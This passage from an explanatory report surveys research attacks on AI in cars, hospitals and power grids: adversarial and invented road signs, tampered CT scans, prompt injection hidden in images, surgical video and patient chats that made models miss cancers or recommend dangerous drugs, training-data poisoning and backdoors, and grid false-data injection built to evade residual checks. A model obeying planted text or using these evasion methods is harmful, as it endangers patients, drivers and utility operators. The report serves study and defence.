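The 6.67% is a share of combinations, not the chance that a driver who meets an altered sign will have trouble. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because they counted every car sold by all five brands but tested only one model from each of four.

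The test also measured only what the dashboard showed. In many cars, sign recognition just informs the driver, who can still recognize a stop sign with stickers on it.

### What a car does once it has seen a sign

While investigating why so many attacks had failed, Wang and colleagues found that some cars store a sign after detecting it briefly. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds and then hid it for up to a minute. When they drove past the sign's position, three of the four cars behaved as if it were still there, in every run. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but the three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

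An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could notice it. An attacker who wants to invent a sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car has n separate chances to notice a sign as it approaches, and the attack works on each of them with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of inventing a false one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

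If an attack has a 90% chance of working on each of 20 independent attempts, it will hide a sign only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), because all 20 attempts must work. It is almost certain to invent a sign, which takes only one success. Even with a 10% success rate per attempt, it would invent a sign 88% of the time. At any given success rate, inventing a sign is never harder than hiding one.

Treating each moment as independent is a simplification, because an attack's successes probably cluster. In the extreme case, the attack works either at every moment or at none, and the chances of hiding a sign and of inventing one both equal p. The real chance of hiding a sign is probably between pⁿ and p, and the real chance of inventing one is probably between p and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

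The number of chances depends on the distance d at which the car can first detect the sign, the car's speed v, and the time t for which it must see the sign in order to store it:

n = d / (v × t)

At 30 mph, with a sign visible from 30 metres and a storage time of a tenth of a second, n (the number of storage periods while the sign is visible) is about 22. If storage takes a full second, n is only about 2, and an attack with p = 0.9 (the chance of success in each period) hides the sign 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues know only that one second was enough for the three cars to store a sign. They illustrate the effect with values of n from 2 to 5. With n = 5 and p = 0.5, an attack has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of making the car detect a nonexistent one.

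The formula also suggests that the slow speed of the road tests helped the cars. At 5 mph a car has six times as many chances to detect a sign as at 30 mph. With a storage time of a tenth of a second, an attack that defeated 99% of those chances would hide the sign about 80% of the time at 30 mph but only about 26% at 5 mph. The true difference is probably smaller, because successive views are more alike at low speed. Still, the 28 failed attacks out of 30 in a car park may overstate how well the cars would do on a road.

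Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to rescore the published attacks. They printed the patches, filmed them outdoors at distances up to 30 metres, and measured how often each one hid a stop sign in each five-metre stretch. They then calculated the chance that the attack would succeed over the whole distance, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack that hides a stop sign | Model it was designed on: average over frames | Same model, with sign memory | Six other models: average over frames | Same six, with sign memory |
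|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE shows how an average over distances can mislead. On the model it was designed for, it hid the sign in 89% of frames within five metres but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres. A car with sign memory would almost certainly store the sign while still 15 to 20 metres away, so hiding it at closer range would make no difference.

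SIB hides a stop sign, and the same team also designed an attack that makes a false one appear. On the model both attacks were designed for, hiding worked in about three times as many frames as the false sign. With sign memory, the false sign succeeds more often, at 87.6% against 45.1% for hiding. On the six other models, the false sign succeeds 64.2% of the time and hiding 12.4%.

Memory does not fully explain the car park results, because the only car that was fooled had it and the car without it never was. The patches probably didn't transfer to the model in the car without memory, while the two that fooled the other car must have worked from the moment the stop sign came into range. Wang and colleagues therefore describe memory as one possible major factor. They do not know what would happen if an attacker made one sign look like another, because that depends on whether a later reading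 replaces the stored one.

Their road tests covered only attacks that hide real signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the corresponding test for invented signs. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that a detector identifies as a traffic sign but most people do not. Of 121 people shown these pictures, 21% thought they saw a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. People seem to recognise a stop sign mostly by the word on it, while detectors depend more on its shape and colour.

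The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres across and drove two production cars past them, ten times for each arrangement. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing in 97% of runs. The team moved each car away from the site between runs to clear its memory.

This result matches the formulas' predictions, but the cars' memory may have had little to do with it. In separate outdoor tests, a research detector read the false speed limit in more than 96% of frames, so a car with no memory would probably have been fooled too. The result comes from two cars and two kinds of sign on one sunny afternoon, and again concerns only the display. In a simulator, however, a car running open driving software stopped for an invented stop sign in all ten runs.

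Because the car remembers signs it has seen, false signs are also harder to defend against than hidden ones. A filter only has to reveal a hidden sign for a moment, but it has to block a false sign the whole time. The strongest of three patch filters tried against DiffSign still let 44% of the false signs through, and with it in place the detector found only 4% of real signs.

### What the makers said

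Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies alongside a summary of its research. The researchers had also taken over the steering by breaking into the car's computer. Tesla said that it had fixed the main flaw behind this attack with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before it received the report. It dismissed the stickers as "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot". But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post.

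The driver is a real safeguard, and Tesla sold the system partly on the basis that the owner was responsible for watching the road. But this safeguard depends on the driver noticing the error in time, and it works better for steering than for braking. A driver can steer back from a false lane within a second or two, but if the car makes an emergency stop for a phantom, the car behind may hit it before the driver can override the braking. A robotaxi has no driver to correct either error.

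Tesla also said that the report did not qualify for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws (InsideEVs, *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*). Six years later, *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) reported that the flashing lights of emergency vehicles can disrupt object detectors. Tesla thanked the researchers but took the same position, saying that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside the bounty.

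Feldman and colleagues started from 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a car fitted with police-style lights, then ran the film through four open-source detectors. The detectors' confidence that the film showed a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but fluctuated with the lights on, falling below 0.4 in three of the four detectors.

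The team had no access to Tesla's own detector, so it tested a Tesla's camera with other developers' software. The crashes were accidents, and investigators named driver distraction as a primary cause. But the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights. An attacker could buy such lights, though nothing suggests that anyone has used them in an attack.

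Responding to Nassi and colleagues about their phantoms, Mobileye said there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", and Tesla declined to comment on how a car behaves after manual modifications. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all the cars in their car-park test, including the one whose stop-sign function failed, but report no response or fix. They also did not name the vulnerable model, so someone who owns one of the five listed models cannot find out whether theirs is affected. Withholding the name protects drivers from copycat attacks, but it also removes one reason for the maker to act quickly.

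In its 2019 statement, Tesla said it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by anything in the Tencent report. This claim deserves some weight because Tesla collects a great deal of data from its cars. But a car that is fooled by a false lane line treats it as a real one, so someone would have to inspect the road to find the stickers. The researchers were the attackers in all of the tests, so the tests show that some functions on some cars can be fooled, which is stage two, but not how often anyone else tries.

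### Newer driving software

Most of these results concern cars in which separate programs find signs, follow lanes and decide what to do. Tesla began to abandon that design in 2024. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced those separate programs with one end-to-end network trained on data from its customers' cars. Any memory for signs in such a network is learned, and it may not last until the car has passed the sign. The formulas for hiding and inventing signs may therefore not apply, and the 2019 test in which stickers fooled a Model S is weak evidence of how a Tesla bought today would respond.

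There seems to be no published road test of these attacks on a robotaxi or on a production car with end-to-end software. *Off the Rails* (2026), one of several recent studies that come close, tested patches against end-to-end research planners, but on recorded drives, in which the scene does not change when the planner picks a different path. Across all the recordings, the patches lowered one planner's score by at most 3.3%. The paper attributes this small effect to the limits of a single patch that has to work everywhere, because digital attacks badly degraded the same planner's performance.

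Openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to many ordinary cars, is the closest to a product among the systems tested in recent work. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found it highly susceptible to patches aimed at its cruise control and lane centring. Even without an attack, Openpilot often failed to detect a vehicle close in front and controlled its speed unsafely. *Beyond the Glow* tested glowing road markings against lane detectors, first digitally and then on a device running Openpilot, and reports that the physical tests confirmed the risk.

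Other teams have tested commercial sensors separately from production cars. A stereo camera judges distance by matching points between two slightly different views, and repeating stripes create several equally plausible matches. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to make a commercial stereo camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or up to 12 metres too close. In a driving test, half a second of false distance readings was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework, though not in a car on sale.

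Many cameras combine a short and a long exposure to capture bright and dark areas in one scene. Domeke (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used pulsed light to make the two exposures inconsistent, which darkened or washed out the picture on eight camera platforms, including automotive ones. The test does not show how a car would respond to the spoiled picture.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a whole vehicle, the researchers' own test car, on closed roads in an industrial park, with one team member holding a remote emergency brake. Nobody has published the same kind of test on a robotaxi. This may be mainly because researchers can rent a car such as a Nissan Sentra, but would need an operator to lend them a robotaxi.

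## Experiments on medical AI

Hospitals are about as hard to get access to for experiments as robotaxis, so researchers have mostly attacked medical AI using stored scans, simulated patients and recordings of operations. One team also tried part of its attack inside a working hospital, with the hospital's permission.

### Adding and removing tumours

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, altered CT scans of the lungs so that healthy patients seemed to have cancer and patients with cancer seemed healthy. They used a generative adversarial network, a method that trains two models against each other. The generator, G, fills in a blank in a picture, and the discriminator, D, estimates the probability that a picture is real. In its simplest form, the training looks for

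min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(m)))]

where x is a real block of tissue, m is a block with its centre blanked out, and E is an average over the training scans. As the discriminator gets better at telling real blocks from completed ones, the generator has to produce more realistic tissue.

The team trained one generator on tumours and another on lung tissue with only tiny, harmless nodules. To alter a scan, a program cuts out a small block, blanks the centre, fills it in with one of the generators, and pastes the block back. Because the editing is automatic, the program could run on a hospital's network in the short time between the scan and the diagnosis.

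Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing about the attack. The program had added tumours to 30, removed them from another 30 and left 20 unaltered. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with tumours removed. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the unaltered scans. A lung-screening model that had won a million-dollar competition reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. Once the radiologists knew about the attack, they read a further set of scans and still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed.

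An attacker has to alter a scan before the radiologist sees it. Mirsky and colleagues hid a small computer between a hospital's CT scanner and its network, and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The scan was sent in readable form, even over a connection that should have encrypted it. Within ten minutes the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 members of staff. Someone with those passwords could probably read patients' records or lock the image archive for ransom, without needing AI to alter scans. The advantage of altering scans is secrecy, because a hospital hit by ransomware knows it has been attacked.

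The experiment is mainly an attack using AI, though it is often cited as an attack on medical AI. The altered scan would do the same damage in a hospital that had no AI. It also fools the screening model, and the usual safeguard of having a radiologist check the software's answer fails because the radiologist looks at the same altered scan.

*Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compared methods for detecting tampered scans. A more basic remedy would be for the scanner to digitally sign each image, so that any later change would invalidate the signature. Old equipment is an obstacle. Mirsky and colleagues learned that hospitals seldom encrypt scans on their internal networks, partly because many older scanners and archives do not support encryption.

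An attacker who wants to deceive only the software can leave the tumour in the image and add faint noise, as in the evasion attacks on road-sign detectors. The conference abstract *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025) tested this on images of 18 cancers. Noise designed with full knowledge of MedGemma, a medical model with public parameters, succeeded against it more than 80% of the time. Noise designed on other models succeeded 44% of the time against GPT-5 and 6% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Planted instructions, which require no knowledge of the model and no mathematics, succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5 and 48% against Claude 4 Sonnet.

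### Why prompt injection works

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Suppose a hospital's software asks a model to summarise a discharge letter. The software joins the developer's standing instructions, s, the doctor's request, q, and the letter, d, and the model calculates

p(next token | s, q, d)

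The model processes all three texts in the same calculation. Developers put markers between them and train the model to give s more weight than d, but this training only shifts the probabilities, so a sentence in the letter can still work as an instruction. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) write in *What the model knows but does not say* that these models "have no formal way to tell instructions from data".

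Databases once had a similar flaw. A visitor to a website could type a command into a box meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equally clean way to separate the two for language models, because a model has to interpret the letter to summarise it. A discharge letter also contains many legitimate instructions, such as "stop aspirin a week before surgery", which the model should report but not carry out.

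Words written on a scan can influence the answer of a vision-language model (VLM) much as typed words do, because the model converts the image into numbers that join the same sequence as the text.

Planted text can also change the model's recommendation without giving it an instruction, for example by making a false claim about a new guideline. Such claims are harder to filter out than instructions because real medical records contain many true statements that look like them.

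### Hidden text in cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four VLMs on images of 18 confirmed cancers. The images were CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides, three of each. The team asked each model to describe the image, and in 594 attacks added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction was in the typed prompt, in the image or in another image shown just before it. Instructions in images were written in lettering that was plain, tiny or so faint that a person would probably miss it.

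| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint lettering worked about as well as plain lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, missed 33% of the cancers with faint lettering, compared with 58% with plain lettering. Even without an attack, all four models were too inaccurate for diagnosis, although the team had chosen cancers that were easy to see. The attack did not remove the cancer from the picture, so a doctor could still see it.

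Clusmann and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add the text before an image reaches the hospital, since hospitals receive many images from outside clinics on discs or through shared servers. But the attacker could also replace the scan with a healthy patient's, which would deceive the radiologist as well. Hidden text would be the better choice only if the model's answer had some effect before a doctor looked at the scan, for example by moving it down the list of urgent cases.

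The other way is a malicious browser extension that changes what a doctor sends to the model. Such an extension can generally also change what the doctor sees on the page, so it could show a false answer directly, no matter how well the model resisted injection.

Misleading text can also get into an image by accident. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) cites a study of tissue slides in which the injected text was incidental, with no intent to deceive. A hospital that finds a label misleading its software therefore can't conclude that someone put it there to mislead.

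### False advice to simulated patients

A patient who asks a chatbot for medical advice may have nobody to check the answer, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan again. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They attacked half of the conversations and kept the other half for comparison.

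Each conversation had six turns. At the third turn, a program added the attacker's text to the patient's message. The researchers then checked whether the model recommended the attacker's treatment at the fourth turn. For moderately risky advice, the program added text tailored to the patient's situation. For the most dangerous advice, such as taking thalidomide during pregnancy, the added text cited invented studies and guidelines.

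The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without an attack, the models gave unsafe recommendations in 4 of 108 conversations. The attacks succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The unsafe advice persisted to the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

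The headline figure combines very different kinds of advice. In 45 of the attacked conversations, the attack aimed to make the AI recommend red ginseng, a herbal remedy, and all 45 succeeded. Some of these recommendations were dangerous, as when the patient had cancer or was bleeding, but others mainly risked delaying proper treatment. Of the remaining 63 attacks, which promoted opioids and other hazardous drugs, 57 (90%) succeeded.

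In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on three leading models of the time. It succeeded in five of five runs with GPT-5, five of five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These results show that the larger models were not immune, but five runs per model are too few to give a reliable success rate. An attack that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

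For this follow-up, the team simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, which gives an attacker the same power as the extension in the cancer study. The attacker could display any advice, steal the patient's password, or send the patient to a shop selling the drug, and so would have little need to manipulate the model.

Prompt injection matters more when the attacker has no other access. Someone who can only publish a web page or submit a document can't change what appears on the patient's screen, but may still influence a model that reads it. *MPIB* (2026), a set of medical test cases, therefore separates injections in the user's message from injections in documents that the software retrieves. It also measures whether the answer would harm a patient, since a model can follow a planted instruction and still give safe advice.

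### False status messages in surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models on 100 short video clips of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy. The models had to find needles, sponges, specimen bags, polyps and bleeding, recognise the stage of an operation, and judge the surgeon's technique and whether the view was good enough to cut safely. The attacks added a false statement either to the typed question or to a corner of the video, where it looked like a status message from another monitoring system. The on-screen message appeared in one frame, in the first half of the clip or throughout. The team ran every test three times.

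| Share of answers that were correct | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-o4-mini-high | Qwen 2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| False statement in the question | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Message in the first frame only | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Message in the last frame only | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Message in the first half | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
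| Message throughout | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

A single frame reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy by about a third, even though a frame in most of these clips lasts a twenty-fifth of a second, too short for anyone in the operating theatre to read.

The scores without an attack may overstate the models' ability. In the tests for needles, sponges, bags, polyps and bleeding, every clip contained what the model was asked to find, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added ten clips without bleeding, and Qwen 2.5-VL wrongly reported bleeding in 30% of its answers with no attack. When the video carried a false message that bleeding had been detected, the model was right only 3% of the time.

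The researchers also disguised the message as an ordinary equipment readout. GPT-o4-mini-high detected real bleeding in 80% of its answers without an attack and in 50% with either the disguised or the obvious message. With the disguised message, Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate fell only from 100% to 93%.

In another test, the models had to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The false message in the video also made these descriptions less accurate, especially for flow and amount, so it seems to change how a model describes the scene and not just its final answer. Working through these steps made Qwen 2.5-VL more resistant to the message and GPT-o4-mini-high less resistant.

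The attacker in this study intercepts the video between the endoscope and the model. If that connection carries only a copy for the AI, the surgeon's screen is unaffected, and the surgeon will probably notice serious bleeding. An attacker who controls the main feed could freeze or blank the surgeon's picture during an operation, which would be much worse than a false message from the software. The attack on sponge detection is perhaps more worrying, because nobody can see a sponge once the patient is closed up, but it would matter mainly in a hospital that had let the software replace the nurses' count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are.

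All three studies used general-purpose models, none of which was part of a medical system treating patients. For hospitals, the attacks are at stage one of the scale, or stage two if a general chatbot counts as the product.

### Tests on newer models

The companies have since released successors to every commercial model in these three studies. It is hard to say whether the successors are safer. Shiroshima and Takemoto used the same kinds of image as the 2025 cancer study, and the same number of each (three). GPT-5 followed 57% of the planted instructions, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, but Claude 4.1 Opus followed 69%, compared with 33% for Claude 3 Opus. The two teams may have counted successes differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no general improvement. In the surgical videos, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

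*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, June 2026) seems to be the published medical test with the most recent commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. The researchers added one false sentence to each question, such as an invented exception to a treatment rule, to support a wrong answer. Average accuracy across 11 model set-ups fell from 71.1% to 38.0%.

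High accuracy on the original questions did not protect models from the attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 83.5%, but the false sentence turned 65.0% of its correct answers into wrong ones. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower, at 81.3%, and lost 36.1% of its correct answers. False sentences attributed to a guideline, a discharge note or another authority were the most effective, with an average success rate of 69.5%.

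These rates probably overstate the danger in a real record, which usually contains true evidence as well. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a true statement supporting the right answer along with a false one for every wrong answer, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no additions. The stronger commercial models then changed fewer than 10% of their correct answers. When clinicians and medical researchers checked a sample of the test items with the false sentence added, they judged the original answer still right in only 84.3% of reviews, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable.

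Medical tests of the leading companies' models from late 2026 are hard to find and may not exist yet. The newest studies of defences, from October and November, used smaller open models.

### False medicine in training data

Poisoning a model's training data affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas prompt injection affects one conversation or record at a time. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the training text more probable, so if that text includes many false statements about a drug, the model becomes more likely to produce such statements.

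In early 2025 Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University tested the effect of corrupting The Pile, a large public dataset for training language models. According to NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, using about 2,000 false articles, and that the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

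The share is tiny because it is measured against the whole collection, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. But if only 10,000 genuine articles discussed a particular treatment, adding 2,000 false ones would make a sixth of the text on that treatment false. However, a 4.8% increase is modest, and the attacker can't choose which patient it affects.

This attack requires less access than any of the others, since anyone can publish a web page. The NYU team showed that an attacker could hide false articles in a page's code, where visitors would not see them but a program collecting training data might. But the researchers added the false text to the dataset themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much planted text would get past companies' filters. NYU Langone also names GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets, but altering a copy of The Pile cannot change a model that another company has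 already trained.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has reported that the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. In its experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on much more text. If the same holds for even larger models, an attacker would not need to write more documents as training sets grow. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding extends to those models or to more harmful behaviour.

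Someone with the finished model file can be more precise. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported that changing 1.1% of a model's parameters was enough to implant chosen false facts, while the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false facts. Without any access to a hospital, an attacker could upload an altered model to a public library and wait for the hospital to download it. An intruder could also replace the file on a hospital's server, but someone with that access can already do a great deal of other damage.

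### Defences for clinical language models

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the prompt. Clusmann and colleagues told the four VLMs to answer ethically, had a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer, and tried both defences together. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical prompt cut the share of attacks that succeeded against it from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy received the same altered image as the first, so it was vulnerable to the same attack.

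Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, found the same weakness in systems where several models discuss a patient before they decide. One planted passage can move most of the models to the same wrong answer. The researchers tested seven existing defences on exam questions about patients, using eight kinds of planted text. They measured success as

cases that change from the right answer to the attacker's ÷ cases that were right without an attack

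The attacks succeeded 60.9% of the time against one such system, built on the open model Llama 3.3, when it had no defence, and 61.1% of the time when its prompt included a warning. The best existing defence, a program called PromptArmor that finds and deletes planted text, reduced the success rate to 23.9%. However, PromptArmor looks for instructions, and it flagged nothing in two further sets of test cases where the planted text used persuasion instead of instructions.

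Sakib and colleagues noticed that a model which had followed a planted passage usually rejected the passage when asked about it separately, and they built a defence on this. A small model first separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A second model checks whether any judgments support the system's decision. If so, it compares every judgment with the findings, deletes those that the findings don't support, and has the system decide again.

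The new defence reduced the attack success rate to between 4% and 7%, and accuracy on untouched questions fell by less than one percentage point. When the system had followed the planted text, the first step classified the text correctly in 97% of cases, the second sent the case on in 96%, and the third rejected the text in 87%. If the steps fail independently, the defence catches about 81% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed (0.97 × 0.96 × 0.87).

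An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. Few attackers would see a hospital's answers, but one with a copy of the same system could practise on it. The defence also sometimes deletes true judgments that the model can't confirm. On the hardest questions, adding a true statement that supported the right answer raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it. The defence doesn't check the findings in the record, so an attacker who can change a laboratory result there will get past it.

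Hauke and colleagues looked for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. They used a tool to translate this activity into ordinary sentences, which a second model read without seeing the original input. In one test, planted text made Gemma 3, an open model from Google, leave the diseases out of its summary of a discharge letter. The second model detected the attack in 49 of 50 cases from the translated activity, but in only 2 of 50 from the summary, which looked ordinary and reassuring.

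The method was much weaker against the most effective attack in the study. That attack made Gemma 3 recommend a particular blood-pressure drug in 50 of 50 cases, listed among other suitable drugs and with no sign of outside influence. Reading the model's internal activity exposed the attack in 7 of 50 cases, and reading its answers exposed it in none. With Llama 3.3, the method flagged attacked and clean letters equally often. A hospital could use the method only on a model whose internal activity it can read, which rules out most commercial models unless the company that provides the model runs the check.

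False alarms would be a problem even where detection works well. In the discharge-letter test, the reader flagged 1 of 50 clean letters. Suppose that one letter in 10,000 contained an attack, and that the reader caught 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of clean letters. The chance that a flagged letter really contained an attack would be

(0.98 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.5%

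Staff would check about 200 letters for each attack they found, and would probably stop checking carefully long before they found one.

To detect false answers from poisoned models, Alber and colleagues proposed comparing a model's answers with a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments. NYU Langone reports that this caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. Because the method checks only the answer, it might also catch some false statements caused by prompt injection. It would miss a summary that leaves out a tumour, because the omission adds no false relationship.

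Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend limiting what a deceived model can do. Before buying a model, a hospital should trace its origin and have it tested for backdoors. Once the model is in use, it should have access only to the data and functions it needs, and a clinician should approve any change to a patient's record. The proposal has not been trialled, and the approval step depends on the clinician having time to read what the model wrote. Approval would stop a planted instruction from changing a prescription unnoticed, but would help less with a tumour missing from a scan, because the clinician would have no reason to object.

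## Experiments on AI in power grids and water plants

Operators of power grids and waterworks usually cannot check the equipment in person, because it may be spread over hundreds of kilometres. They see it only as readings on a screen, so someone who falsifies the readings can mislead both the operators and any AI that uses the same data. Most of the experiments concern AI detectors that have learned what normal readings look like and raise an alarm when readings look abnormal.

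### Where utilities use AI

In December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies sort uses of AI by level of control. They follow the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into layers, from machinery at the bottom to company offices at the top.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Source of data for training models |
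| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a safe state |
| 2 | Control systems and operators' screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Monitoring and data archives for a whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office work, analysis of plant and office data for signs of attack |

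The examples include potential uses as well as established ones, so they don't show how many utilities have installed any of this.

An attacker's reach depends on the level at which the AI runs. Instructions planted in a maintenance report might fool a language model in the office, but the wrong answer would still have to reach the machinery. The agencies recommend that plants push data out to the AI and give it no permanent connection back in. A planner might still order the wrong repair on the model's advice, but the model could not directly operate equipment such as valves.

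The agencies want to keep language models out of safety decisions because the models sometimes invent plausible facts, which could lead an operator to run equipment in an unsafe state. This can happen without an attack.

Where AI only gives advice, the agencies suggest that engineers review its recommendations as they would any other proposed change. They are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. For these systems, they want safety limits or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. They also say utilities should decide in advance how bad the AI's output must get before the plant returns to ordinary automation, and plan how staff would bypass the AI.

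These fail-safes work best when the AI visibly breaks down. If an attacker keeps the AI's output plausible, nothing prompts staff to switch it off.

### False readings that agree with one another

The best-known method of falsifying grid readings is older than the AI detectors. A grid operator can't measure everything, and every meter is slightly wrong, so a program estimates the state of the grid from all the readings together. Let x be the state (the voltages throughout the network), z the list of readings and e the meters' errors. Then

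z = h(x) + e

where h(x) is the list of readings that perfect meters would give in state x. The program looks for the estimate x̂ that brings h(x̂) as close as possible to z, and gives more weight to accurate meters. The mismatch that remains is the residual:

r = ‖z − h(x̂)‖

This is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If r is above a set threshold, the program reports bad data.

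Suppose one substation supplies two towns, A and B, without losing any power on the way. One meter measures A's demand, another B's, and a third the total. The state is the pair of demands (x₁, x₂), and h(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂). The meters are equally accurate, and the threshold is 2 megawatts (MW).

| All figures in MW | Meter A | Meter B | Total | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
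| True readings | 50 | 30 | 81 | 50.3 | 30.3 | 0.6 |
| Attacker raises meter A | 62 | 30 | 81 | 58.3 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Attacker raises meter A and the total | 62 | 30 | 93 | 62.3 | 30.3 | 0.6 |
| Attacker raises meter A and lowers meter B | 62 | 18 | 81 | 62.3 | 18.3 | 0.6 |

Raising meter A alone by 12 MW sets off the alarm, because the town readings no longer add up to the total. An attacker who controls only that meter could raise it by about 4.5 MW before the residual reached the threshold. An attacker who also controls a second meter can move the estimate by any amount without changing the residual. The test also depends on having a spare meter, because any pair of readings from the two town meters alone would be consistent.

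The same trick works on a grid of any size. To shift the estimate by c, the attacker adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings. The mismatch between the false readings and the shifted estimate is then

z + h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) − h(x̂ + c) = z − h(x̂)

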